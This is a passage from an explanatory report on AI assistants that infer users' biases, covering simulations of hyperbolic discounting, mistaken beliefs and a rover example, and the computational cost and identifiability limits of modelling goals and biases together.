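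In one simulation, a person wants to go to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + γt), which can reverse their preferences as they approach the shop. Suppose the doughnut is worth 1, the vegan meal is worth 2 and three steps farther away, and γ is 7.5, the value in the simulation. Six steps from the shop, the person values the doughnut at 0.022 and the meal at 0.029. One step from the shop, they value the doughnut at 0.118 and the meal at 0.065.

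So if the assistant takes the shortest route, the person will override it at the shop. After one or more overrides, the assistant in the simulation learned to take a detour that was two steps longer but avoided the temptation. This worked only if the effort of overriding was between about 0.2 and 0.4. The person rejected the detour too when the effort was lower, and when it was higher they didn't stop for a doughnut, so the assistant could take the shortest route.

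In another simulation, the person believed that diagonal moves always failed, when they failed only 10% of the time. The assistant worked out this belief within about ten steps. It then found places where the person would allow a diagonal move, and got more reward than either the person alone or an assistant that ignored the person's belief.

An assistant that knows a person holds a mistaken belief can't always work around it. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has to collect good rocks and can measure their quality from a distance. The assistant knows the sensor is accurate, but the person thinks it is poor and overrides any attempt to pick up a rock the rover has measured only from far away. The assistant could repeat the measurement until the person is convinced, but this might take longer than driving to every rock.

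### The price of a larger hidden state

Every bias multiplies the number of possible kinds of people the assistant has to consider. With 100 goals and three biases that can each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations. The assistant also has to predict behavior separately for each combination, which means planning from the point of view of a person with that goal and those biases.

In the day-trip task, De Peuter and Kaski ran 750,000 simulations for each piece of advice, even though they looked only two suggestions ahead. They calculated each simulated person's choices with a separate search of up to 500 steps. To make this manageable, they represented the assistant's belief about the person with 1,024 weighted combinations of goals and biases, sampled 100 of them for each decision, and stored results for reuse. Çelikok and colleagues worked out the behavior of every candidate person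 in advance. That is practical in a small grid, where many views of the task lead to the same behavior.

The larger model still has fixed parts. The designer has to list the possible goals and biases, and decide how a person with each bias acts and responds to advice. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant gave equally good advice despite a small error in its model, which set a rationality parameter to 2 when it really varied from 1 to 4. But they did not test it with people whose biases were missing from the list. Both groups used only simulated people, whose behavior followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret it.

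More data may not help the assistant separate biases from goals. De Peuter and Kaski cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observations cannot always identify both. Someone who rejects every distant museum and is never offered a nearby one may dislike museums or changing the route. The assistant can find out which by varying its suggestions, but it cannot determine which of a person's conflicting wishes is the goal, however long it watches. Çelikok and colleagues treat the wish for a doughnut as a bias because their imagined user has asked for help eating healthily. If the designer treated it as part of the goal, the assistant would learn from the same override to stop at the shop.
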